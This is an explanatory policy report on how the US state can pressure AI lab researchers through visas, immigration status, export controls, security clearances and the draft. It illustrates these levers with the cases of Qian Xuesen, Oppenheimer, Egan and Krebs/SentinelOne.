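# Immigration Status, Security Clearances and Mobilization as State Leverage over AI Research Staff

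## Who works at AI companies and what the state can withhold from them

Governments usually deal with AI companies by licensing them, buying from them, fining them or taking them to court, but they also hold powers over the people who work there. A consular officer can refuse an engineer a visa, immigration authorities can end her permission to work, export rules can bar her from a model she helped build, and a security office can shut her out of classified projects. In wartime, a state can call its own citizens into service. Legislators and presidents created most of these powers for border control, secrecy and defense, long before today's AI industry existed. The powers matter to that industry because the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), draw on a small pool of researchers, a large share of whom came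 from abroad.

A government can deny such an employee a visa, a residence permit or a security clearance, and the employer can neither prevent this nor make up for it. A company can hire a lawyer, keep paying a salary or move someone to an office in London, but it cannot issue visas, permits or clearances itself. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that when Anthropic filed papers for a share offering in 2026, it warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel."

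The United States has the most leverage through immigration status because so many foreign researchers live there. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), thirty Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States in 2025 for every one in China who had moved the other way.

### How many researchers come from abroad

The usual starting point is the finding in *Voices of Innovation*, a brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* dates the figure to July 2023, but the data are older. CSET took AI papers published between 2010 and 2021 and listed the 100 US-based authors with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the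 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines paper and citation counts. The lists overlapped and yielded 217 people, whose careers CSET checked as of September 2022. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

These were eminent people, and most were not AI company staff. About 74 percent held university posts while they were publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. Only 34 percent then worked solely in industry. The 70 percent figure therefore describes the senior ranks of American AI research a few years ago fairly well, but it is at best a rough guide to who trains models in 2026.

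MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, looked at researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference had accepted, first in 2019 and again in December 2022, which gives a younger and broader sample. It treated the country of a person's undergraduate degree as their country of origin. Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38 percent had first degrees from China, up from about 27 percent in 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US AI's 'Hidden Ally' China... "40% of Elite Researchers Are Zhongchuk*. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts researchers of American and Chinese origin together at 75 percent of the US total. Subtracting the 38 percent leaves about 37 percent with American first degrees, so roughly 63 percent had foreign ones. The 2019 breakdown in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025)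 implies a foreign share of 69 percent, so that share fell slightly by 2022 while the Chinese part of it grew.

The 38 percent figure is often mislabeled. Just Security gives it as the Chinese-educated share of everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences, wherever they worked. But MacroPolo had already found a share of 47 percent among authors worldwide in 2022. The 38 percent figure fits researchers at US institutions, a group that included current graduate students in MacroPolo (2020), the first edition of the tracker.

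Neither study counted people by legal status, and legal status decides what a government can do to them. Four groups are easily confused:

- **Foreign-born** people include a researcher who arrived from India at the age of four and became a citizen at sixteen. Immigration officers have almost no hold on her.
- **Foreign-educated** people include an American with a doctorate from Cambridge. CSET's merged category takes him in, since any degree from abroad is enough. MacroPolo's method can err the other way: a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Berkeley counts as American.
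- **Non-citizens** include permanent residents, the holders of green cards, who may live and work in the country indefinitely.
- **Visa holders**, in the loose everyday sense, are non-citizens with temporary permission to study or work. They are the most exposed.

Even specialists conflate these groups. MacroPolo describes 42 percent of top-tier researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working outside their own country, but it inferred their origin from their degrees. CSET is more careful and makes no claim about anyone's immigration status.

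Researchers' immigration status also changes over time. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at US institutions in 2025, 41 of those in companies. Six years is long enough for a student to become a permanent resident, and some of the 87 presumably have. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) gives a measure closer to legal status. It cites CSET research showing that more than half of the students who finished US doctoral programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2015 through 2017 were foreign nationals. These graduates were at the start of their careers, and most of the foreign nationals among them still needed a visa for whatever they did next.

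Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs have recruited heavily from abroad, but company-level figures are not public, according to Just Security. The government does publish data on the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Meta received about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, second only to Amazon, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries over the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to Rahman. Neither number can be converted into a share of research staff, because Meta's covers every kind of job in a very large company, Anthropic's may include people who have since left, and both omit recent graduates, holders of other visas and permanent residents. A majority of top AI researchers in the United States have foreign origins, but the share of frontier lab staff whom the government could send home is smaller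 and, from public sources, unknown.

### The ladder of status

A foreign researcher in the United States typically moves from a student visa to a work visa, then to permanent residence and perhaps citizenship. O'Brien (2026), in *Closing America's Front Door*, points out that a foreign scientist needs specific government approval at each step, whereas an American scientist can move from study to employment without asking the government.

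| Rung | Who sponsors it | What ends it | Time allowed once the study or job stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status (F-1) | A university or other school | Leaving the course or breaking its conditions | 60 days after completing the course |
| Post-study work permission (Optional Practical Training, OPT) | The university recommends, the government approves | The end of its one to three years, or too long without a job | 90 days of unemployment in total, or 150 with the extension for science and engineering graduates |
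| H-1B, for specialized occupations | An employer | The end of the job or of the term, normally six years at most | Up to 60 days |
| O-1, for "extraordinary ability" | An employer or agent | The end of the job or of the term, three years at first and renewable | Up to 60 days |
| Permanent residence | Usually an employer or relative; some researchers petition for themselves | Removal (the legal term for deportation) on listed grounds, or abandoning residence | No limit |
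| Citizenship | Nobody | Renunciation, or a court judgment that a naturalized citizen obtained it unlawfully | No limit |

The government recently tried and failed to tighten its hold on foreign students, who are on the lowest rung. Students have long been admitted for "duration of status", which generally lets them stay for as long as they keep to its conditions (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*). In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would have admitted most of them for a fixed period of up to four years and required them to apply to the government for any extension. The rule would also have cut the time they may remain after finishing a course from 60 days to 30 (Stevens Institute of Technology, *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status*). A federal judge in Massachusetts vacated the rule on November 16, 2026. The old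 system stands unless a higher court stays or reverses the ruling, according to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and one of the plaintiffs.

OPT lets foreign students move from university into company jobs. More college-educated professionals enter the US workforce each year through it than through any work visa program, O'Brien writes, and people on OPT then file most H-1B applications. The department has proposed charging universities $70,000 for a student's first OPT recommendation and $30,000 for a later one. An AI company could lose a recruit over these fees even though it is not a party to the transaction.

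H-1B and O-1 workers depend directly on an employer. An H-1B worker who loses her job can stay if another employer files a petition for her in time, and she can start the new job while the petition is pending. The O-1 is attractive to labs because it has no annual cap, but the Institute for Progress reports that consular officers have turned away many startup founders who could not prove that they did not intend to settle in America.

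The grace period of up to 60 days that both groups now have after a job ends was introduced only in 2017, as Drexel University's *Potential Elimination of the 60-Day Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* notes. It ends sooner if the worker's authorized stay runs out, and the department has discretion to shorten or refuse it, according to IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). In September 2026 the department proposed to abolish it for H-1B and O-1 workers and several smaller categories, including transfers within a company and the visa for Canadian and Mexican professionals. The department argued that the grace period separates a worker's lawful status from the job that justifies it. If the period were abolished, some workers would become removable as soon as they left the sponsoring employer, de Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace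 Period for H-1B and Other Visas*. The proposal has no effect until the department considers public comments and issues a final rule, the immigration law firm Fragomen explains.

Those two months let an engineer who resigns on principle, or loses her job under political pressure, look for work at a rival lab. Without them, she would have to leave the country when she left the company, unless she had already arranged another status. A government that wanted a particular engineer out of the country would then need only to persuade her employer to dismiss her.

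Permanent residents can lose a job without losing the right to stay in the country. Most skilled workers get a sponsor for permanent residence while on an H-1B or similar visa. The law limits people born in any one country to about 7 percent of the yearly total of green cards, so those born in India or China wait longest, even if they now hold another passport. Many stay on H-1B extensions well past the usual six years. This wait is the longest period of government leverage, and it falls most heavily on people from the two countries that supply the most researchers. After five years as a permanent resident, a person can usually apply for citizenship.

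### Visa and status

American law treats a foreigner's visa and immigration status as separate permissions, which can end at different times. A visa, which the State Department issues through a consulate abroad, lets a person seek entry at the border. Status, which the Department of Homeland Security grants, lets them remain in the country and, in some categories, work.

Suppose an Indian engineer works at a lab in San Francisco in H-1B status that runs until September 2028. If the State Department revokes the visa in her passport before then, she can ordinarily keep working, because the admission border officers gave her until that date still stands and her employer has no duty to dismiss her.

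Her position is still much weaker, because in practice she cannot leave the United States and expect to return. If she flies to Vancouver for a conference, she will need a new visa to come back, from the same department that has just canceled the old one. Even researchers in good standing can face months of delay when they renew a visa abroad, according to the Institute for Progress.

The Department of Homeland Security can also try to deport a researcher whose temporary visa the State Department has revoked. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, the revocation is itself a ground for removal, so the department may open a case against her before an immigration judge. The act allows courts to review the revocation only in a removal case where it is the sole ground, so she cannot challenge it in court until the government is already trying to deport her.

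If a researcher faces removal, her employer can pay for lawyers and support her in the case. It can also transfer her to an office abroad, if it has one and she can lawfully take her work there. But its filings cannot require a consulate to issue her another visa.

Losing status while holding an unexpired visa is more common than the reverse, and it draws less notice. If a lab lays off a researcher whose visa looks valid for two more years, her status will still end within 60 days, and the visa gives her no right to stay.

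### Technology and secrets

The state has two further powers over what an employee may see, the first of which comes from export law. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country and may need a license. A foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee, so a Chinese-born researcher with a green card is treated the same under this rule as a colleague born in Ohio. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls that shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two of the company's own models.

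A security clearance is a government decision that a person may be given classified information at one of three levels: confidential, secret or top secret. The holder must also need the particular information for their job. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; a government agency, or a company that already does classified work, must put them forward for a job that requires one. Investigators then look into the candidate's past, and officials weigh the findings against published guidelines, which cover foreign influence, foreign preference and financial trouble, among other things. Just Security suggests that AI labs adapt these guidelines for their own most sensitive posts.

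Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally limits eligibility for security clearances to US citizens. Naturalized citizens qualify, and a second nationality does not automatically disqualify them, although relatives and property abroad can delay an application or lead to its denial. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. One reason is that foreign citizens may owe duties to their own state, which may also be able to pressure them. Another is that American investigators cannot readily check school, police and employment records in many countries.

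Under a narrow exception in the order, an agency with a compelling reason may give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified material for a specific project. Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, and the material may be no more sensitive than what the United States would release to that person's own government. In practice, the last condition rules out Chinese nationals in AI research.

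A lab that takes on classified work must therefore exclude its foreign researchers from that work, which divides its staff by citizenship. Citizens can take part if they get a clearance, but the government can remove them by withdrawing it, and courts seldom question that decision.

Compulsory service also falls mainly on people with more secure legal status. Federal law puts male citizens and permanent residents aged 18 to 25 on the draft register. It exempts men lawfully present on temporary visas, though their home countries may still require them to serve. Congress would have to pass a new law before the government could draft anyone.

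As a researcher moves from student visa to citizenship, the state therefore loses its immigration and export-control powers over them one by one, but it gains leverage through security clearances and mobilization.

| Lever | Visa holder | Permanent resident | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Strong: the State Department can refuse or revoke a visa, with little or no court review | Weak: a returning resident can normally come back and can contest a refusal before an immigration judge | None at the border, though the government can revoke a passport on security grounds |
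| Stay | Strong: status depends on a school or employer, and a revoked visa is a ground for removal | Limited: removal only on listed grounds, after a hearing | None, unless a court first cancels a naturalization |
| Access to technology | Strong: export law can require a license for the individual | None on grounds of nationality | None on grounds of nationality |
| Access to secrets | Ineligible for a clearance; limited access at most | Ineligible for a clearance; limited access at most | Strong: the government can refuse, suspend or withdraw a clearance |
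| Compulsory service | None in the United States; the home country may call | Men aged 18 to 25 are on the draft register | Men aged 18 to 25 are on the draft register |

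## Qian Xuesen, 1950 to 1955: a rocket scientist loses his clearance and is deported

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American records of the time) was a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence who worked on secret rocket projects. Between 1950 and 1955 the US government withdrew his security clearance, ordered his deportation, forbade him to leave, and then let him sail to China, where he took charge of its missile program.

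Qian came to the United States as a student in 1935, took a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. There he joined a handful of rocket enthusiasts nicknamed the Suicide Squad on campus. Their research won the military funding that led to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Caltech Archives' *Qian Xuesen Papers*. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, with the temporary rank of colonel, to question rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun. He became a permanent resident in 1947, and two years later Caltech made him a professor and director of its new jet propulsion center. He also applied for US citizenship in 1949, according to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*, though his wife later denied it.

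### How he lost his work

The Army gave Qian a security clearance during the war although he was not a citizen, which today's rules would almost never allow. By the early 1940s its intelligence officers had heard that he might be a communist, but the Army kept using him. On June 6, 1950, with the Communists in power in Beijing, the Army revoked his clearance, and FBI agents came to question him. They suspected that he had belonged to a Communist Party group in Pasadena in the 1930s. Von Kármán later wrote that the FBI opened its investigation after Qian refused to testify against a friend, the chemist Sidney Weinbaum, who was about to stand trial for perjury.

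Qian could still teach, but he ran a center for jet propulsion, and much of the important work in that field was secret. Within two weeks he announced that he would resign, and he made plans to travel to China. In Marble and Marble (1997), an interview for Caltech's archives, his colleague Frank Marble remembered the trip as a temporary visit to Qian's sick father, who had not yet seen his grandchildren. Qian also complained to Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, who wanted him to stay in the country and referred him to a lawyer.

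In August a packing company told customs officers that some of Qian's papers had secrecy markings, and officials seized his baggage. They told him on August 23 not to leave, arrested him on September 7, and released him on September 23 on $15,000 bail. *Telegram 354 from Geneva*, by the American ambassador Johnson (1955), relays these dates from the Chinese diplomat Wang Bingnan. Other accounts put the arrest a day earlier.

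The evidence against Qian was thin. He admitted that as a graduate student he had gone to social gatherings organized by colleagues who were later accused of party membership, but he denied any political involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory*. Officials found nothing classified in the seized papers. Qian said he had locked his classified documents in an office cabinet and given a colleague the keys. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. Macmillan recounts that a congressional report nevertheless called him a spy in 1999, without evidence according to his supporters. The historian Zuoyue Wang also saw no evidence of spying, according to Persian Heritage's *Qian Xuesen*. It is less certain whether he ever joined the party, since he attended meetings of Weinbaum's group.

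Losing his clearance kept Qian from the central part of his work and gave him a reason to travel. His luggage for the trip then drew the attention of customs, and because he was not a citizen, the Immigration and Naturalization Service could arrest him and seek to deport him. An American colleague with the same friends might also have lost his clearance, but the government could not have deported him and would have needed a criminal conviction to imprison him, like the one it won against Weinbaum.

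### Ordered out and kept in

Immigration officials held a deportation hearing in November 1950. As Marble recalled it, their case was that Qian had been a Communist Party member and had failed to say so when he re-entered the United States after a visit to China. The Internal Security Act of September 1950 had made party membership itself a ground for deportation, so officials did not have to show that a foreigner had spied or done any harm. The Supreme Court later upheld the Act's use against a man who had left the party years before, in *Galvan v. Press* (1954). On April 26, 1951, the Immigration Service declared Qian subject to deportation and forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission.

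He could not leave the United States either. Foreigners needed no exit permit, as Johnson (1955) explained in *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, so the government had to issue an order against each person it wanted to keep from leaving. It issued them against Qian and many other technically trained Chinese. The Justice Department began the practice in late 1950 as a temporary measure, according to Drumright's State Department memorandum of May 1954, *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*. In April 1952 an interdepartmental committee recommended that a Defense Department board decide whose training made their departure dangerous. Some 120 people still in the country were under such orders when Drumright wrote. In March 1953 the head of the Los Angeles immigration district told the *New York Times* that Qian was under both a deportation order and an order not to leave.

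Officials could have had reason both to deport Qian and to bar him from leaving, since a suspected communist who understood American missiles might be a risk in Pasadena and a greater one in Beijing. But no single policy could address both risks, because deporting him would have delivered his knowledge to China, while enforcing the exit ban kept him in the country after the government had declared him unfit to remain.

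The government could reconcile the two orders by waiting until Qian's knowledge was out of date. Marble believed that officials had set a five-year wait, though he knew that others remembered no fixed end date. The diplomatic record better fits an open-ended wait. Three years after the deportation order, Defense officials were still refusing to release Qian, and the ban ended in the first days of a negotiation with China.

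The government also tried to cut Qian off from people who knew secrets. A Navy security officer told Marble that he could keep his clearance only if he limited his contact with Qian to necessary business. Marble ignored the warning, but others with clearances kept away. The Qians' landlady asked them to move out after newspapers reported the case, and the family believed their telephone was tapped.

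### What Caltech could do

Caltech did more for Qian than most employers would have. Its president, Lee DuBridge, who would also testify for J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954, flew to Washington to argue for Qian, and the institute provided a lawyer, according to GALCIT's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a page by Caltech's aeronautics laboratories. Von Kármán and other colleagues wrote to the government on his behalf. Marble thought the trustees wanted to dismiss Qian and that DuBridge resisted them. Qian kept his salary, office and doctoral students, and wrote two books. One of them, *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), became a standard work on automatic control.

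None of this gave him back what he had lost. The Army decided on his clearance, the Immigration Service on his right to remain, and the Justice and Defense Departments on his right to leave. Caltech could only petition them, and it had little to threaten the government with because it depended on the armed forces itself. In 1951 officers pressed it to take on Project Vista, a secret study of battlefield warfare, and DuBridge, in *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)*, thought they had also pressured the trustees.

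Its support may even have weakened the policy of letting his knowledge go stale. Qian had no access to classified projects or secret test results, but he kept developing his own ideas and published steadily. According to Marble, some of his research bordered on classified subjects.

### The talks in Geneva

By 1954 the exit bans had become a diplomatic problem. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, and Washington wanted them back. Drumright thought that few, if any, of the Chinese barred from leaving could endanger American security, and that holding them made Beijing's complaints more plausible. The attorney general and the Defense Department would review the cases only if the State Department promised to trade the Chinese for Americans. Drumright called this trade "dubious morally and legally" because it had nothing to do with the legal basis for holding them. Officials had imposed the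 bans to protect technical knowledge, and some now wanted to keep the Chinese to exchange for prisoners.

The review went ahead, and in June 1954 the State Department (1954) cabled its delegation in Geneva that Defense had so far found only one person who could not be allowed to leave. This was Qian. The department described him as the only guided missile expert at Caltech and added that he no longer wished to go. But on June 15, 1955, he wrote to Chen Shutong, a senior figure in China's legislature, asking for help returning to China. Either the cable was wrong or Qian had changed his mind. Wang Bingnan later argued that many Chinese in America hid their wish to go home because they feared interrogation, which may explain the discrepancy.

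Under Secretary of State Herbert Hoover Jr. (1955) reported in *Telegram 678 to Geneva* that the Immigration Service had lifted every other order barring departure by March 24, 1955, and revoked Qian's on August 3. Ambassadors Johnson and Wang had opened talks in Geneva on August 1. On August 7, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) told Wang to use Qian's letter as proof that the restrictions were still in force. Wang did so the next day, and Johnson replied that Qian was free to leave if he still wished to.

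People have often described Qian's release as a swap for eleven American airmen captured by China during the Korean War, but the timing makes a simple exchange doubtful. China freed the airmen on July 31, before the talks opened and before Washington revoked Qian's order. *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia, 2021) uses Chinese archives to show that Beijing released them to remove an American pretext and prepare for higher-level talks. Chinese diplomats had also tried to avoid trading convicted Americans for students. Marble tended to believe the swap story but could not document it. An unspoken exchange remains possible, since only three days separated the two releases. The talks did give Washington a reason to end a ban that the Defense Department had wanted to keep. The two governments did not agree on the return of civilians until September 10.

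Qian sailed from Los Angeles on September 17 with his wife and two American-born children. The government would have paid the fare, but he paid it himself. He took no technical papers, remembering what had happened in 1950. In Geneva, American diplomats presented his departure as his own free choice, although he was under a deportation order.

### What the United States lost

The exit ban delayed Qian's return to China by five years. If officials had let him sail in August 1950, he would have arrived shortly before China's army entered the Korean War, with fresh knowledge of American rocketry. By 1955 he had seen no recent classified work, but he still had his training, his experience of building a research group from nothing, and the new books he had written. He also had a grievance against the United States, and he never went back.

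Most of the others were less eager to leave than the bans implied. Of 129 technically trained Chinese subject to exit bans in March 1955, only 36 had left by mid-September, according to *Telegram 752 to Geneva* (Dulles, 1955). The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, which put the number detained at about 150, counted 39 departures. Some may have settled down during the years they were unable to go, so the figures cannot show what they would have done in 1951. But they suggest that the government could have kept many of these scientists without forbidding them to leave. If Qian did apply for citizenship in 1949, he had been planning to stay.

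Kimball, who had tried for years to keep Qian in America, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did." In 1956 China made Qian the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defense ministry's missile research organization. He led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles, and his research contributed to the Long March rockets that later carried Chinese astronauts into orbit.

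Many people conclude from this record that the United States gave China a missile program. The Defense Department's judgment supports this view. In 1954 it singled out Qian from more than a hundred trained scientists and engineers as the one it could not release. He had worked on American military rockets and questioned the Germans who built the V-2, experience that probably almost no one else in China had. His standing also helped him win the support of China's leaders for an expensive and uncertain project.

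China might well have built missiles without him. Its leaders wanted them, and the Soviet Union supplied R-2 rockets and advisers in the late 1950s. The first missile China built and launched, in November 1960, was a copy of the R-2. China also had other able scientists. Qian Sanqiang, a nuclear physicist who had worked in France, was central to its atomic bomb, and Qian Ji, who had studied in China, was central to its first satellite. About 1,300 Chinese students had gone home from the United States, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, and the US government had helped pay the fares of some 930 of them. Qian Xuesen's reputation also owes something to politics. From 1989, Chinese officials promoted him as a model party scientist, and the biographies that followed cite no sources for their claims.

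China would probably have built missiles without Qian, because it had Soviet help. His influence was probably greatest after Moscow withdrew its advisers in 1960, when Chinese engineers had to design their own rockets and he had already spent four years training and organizing them. He may have saved the program several years, but any exact figure is a guess. The American loss is easier to establish, because the government forced out one of the country's leading rocket scientists on evidence that never showed he had passed on a secret.

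## Withdrawing clearances: Oppenheimer, Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

The US government could use both secrecy rules and immigration law against Qian. It can use only the secrecy rules against a citizen, but these can end a career in any field where much of the work is classified. In 1954, after almost four weeks of hearings, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, without a hearing. He also ordered them to suspend the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne.

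### How officials grant and withdraw a clearance

After an agency or a cleared company sponsors a candidate, she fills in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check her answers, and adjudicators compare the findings with thirteen guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence last reissued in 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign ties, money, personal and sexual conduct, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, outside activities, and the handling of computers and protected information. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh the whole person, so an old debt she disclosed and repaid counts for less than a small one she hid. But they must resolve any remaining doubt against her, so an engineer with a spotless record can be denied a clearance because her parents live in Shanghai.

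Investigators used to re-examine people with top secret clearances about every five years, and those with secret clearances every ten. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reviews. Computers constantly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security officials to anything new, so an arrest can reopen an engineer's case within days. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and many foreign contacts.

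Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that limits clearances to citizens, also sets out what an agency owes someone whose clearance it means to deny or revoke:

1. The agency gives her a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits.
2. If she asks, it gives her the documents behind the decision, as far as the freedom of information and privacy laws would release them. She may hire a lawyer at her own expense.
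3. She can reply in writing and ask for a review. At some stage she can also appear in person before someone other than the investigators.
4. If she loses the review, she can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. The panel's decision is final unless the head of the agency chooses to decide the appeal personally.

Employees of defense contractors generally get a fuller hearing, and an AI company's cleared staff would usually belong to this group. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance, and therefore his job, because of statements from informants he never met. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing and, with exceptions, a chance to cross-examine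 witnesses.

These protections have large gaps. An agency can suspend someone's access before investigating, which may keep an engineer off her project for months before she has anything to appeal. The head of an agency can skip the steps altogether by determining that following them would harm national security. Order 12968 also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

A person who loses a clearance keeps the duties that came with it. Everyone who gets access signs an agreement not to disclose classified information without permission, which binds them for life unless the government releases them. Those who see the most closely held intelligence also promise to submit writing on related subjects for official review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without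 review, although the government did not contend that the book contained secrets. A researcher who spent a year on an intelligence project might therefore have to submit a paper on a related topic for review decades later. Industry researchers who often publish might mind this more than the risk of losing the clearance.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Oppenheimer became the most influential scientific adviser in Washington. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, which in 1949 recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on the bomb anyway, and Oppenheimer made lasting enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

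In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets while they investigated. Strauss offered Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly, and he refused. On December 23 the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent him a letter suspending his clearance and listing the charges. Nearly all concerned communist friends, relatives and causes from the 1930s and early 1940s. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

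The commission already knew most of this when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The most damaging episode dated from the winter of 1942–43, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he was slow to report the approach and then gave security officers a false account to protect Chevalier.

A board of three heard the case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. The members first spent about a week reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw much of that material. His lead counsel, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, so he had to leave the room whenever testimony touched on secrets. The FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations, including some with his lawyers, and passed reports to Strauss.

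The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets but advised, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed on June 29, by four votes to one. The majority dropped the board's concerns about his conduct on the hydrogen bomb and relied on his associations and on what it called defects of character, chiefly his lies in the Chevalier affair. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, dissented.

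Oppenheimer's consulting contract ran out the next day. The commission could have let it lapse, as the physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out at the hearing: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." But friends with clearances elsewhere in government could then have kept asking for his advice. The formal finding prevented this, and it served as a warning to other scientists that they might be punished for opposing a weapons program.

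Oppenheimer never advised the government on secret matters again. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966 and continued to write and lecture. Because he was already famous and no longer did weapons research himself, he lost influence more than livelihood. A younger weapons physicist would probably have lost both. The government also lost goodwill among physicists, many of whom shunned Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, for testifying that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

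In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the commission's powers. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly, but she did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. The case shows that procedure gives little protection when the officials running it have already made up their minds, though the written charges and published transcript gave Granholm a record to judge.

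### What the Supreme Court decided in *Egan*

The leading case on clearances concerns Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired Trident nuclear submarines. Every job there required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because he had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had left two earlier gun convictions off his application, and had admitted past drinking problems. It then dismissed him. Egan appealed his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such appeals from federal employees. The legal question was whether the board could examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance.

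In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying Egan a clearance. Writing for the majority, Blackmun (1988) said the board could check only whether the Navy had followed the required steps, whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had in fact refused one, and whether Egan could have moved to a post that did not need one.

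Blackmun held that the Constitution gives the president, as commander in chief, control over access to national secrets, whether or not Congress has passed a law about it, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. He also argued that clearance decisions require expertise, because they involve predicting what a person might do under pressure, and that an outside body cannot sensibly say how much risk an agency should accept. His last argument was that under the statute, officials may grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent" with national security, so they should err on the side of refusal. The board required agencies to prove their case on the balance of the evidence, and applying that test to clearances would reverse the presumption against granting them.

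Three justices dissented. Byron White wrote that Congress had provided a separate procedure for dismissing security risks, with a hearing inside the agency. He warned that under the majority's reading, an employee could lose his job over false allegations without ever getting a hearing on them.

Egan had not argued that the Navy punished him for his opinions or his race, so the Court did not decide whether a judge could hear such a claim. Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims even though the statute gave the agency's director nearly complete discretion over dismissals. But *Webster* concerned a job, and the justices did not say how far its reasoning applies to clearances.

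Lower courts and government lawyers have often read *Egan* more broadly than its facts require. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argued that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the president's constitutional powers. Blackmun left Congress a role, writing that courts are reluctant to intervene unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise." In 1994 Congress told the president to set standards under which people losing access would learn the reasons and have an adequate chance to respond, and Clinton issued Executive Order 12968 the following year.

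### Krebs and SentinelOne

Krebs was the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Trump fired him in November 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that technical failures or fraud had decided the presidential election. By 2025 he was chief intelligence and public policy officer at SentinelOne.

On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum directing agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025) reports that he also directed them to suspend the clearances of people at entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, pending a review of whether the clearances served the national interest. Trump accused Krebs of suppressing conservative viewpoints while in office but did not accuse anyone else at SentinelOne of wrongdoing.

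Trump treated a second former official, Miles Taylor, in the same way that day. Taylor had criticized him anonymously while serving in his first administration. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025), the memorandum also suspended clearances at entities associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania. In both cases, people could lose access because of where they worked.

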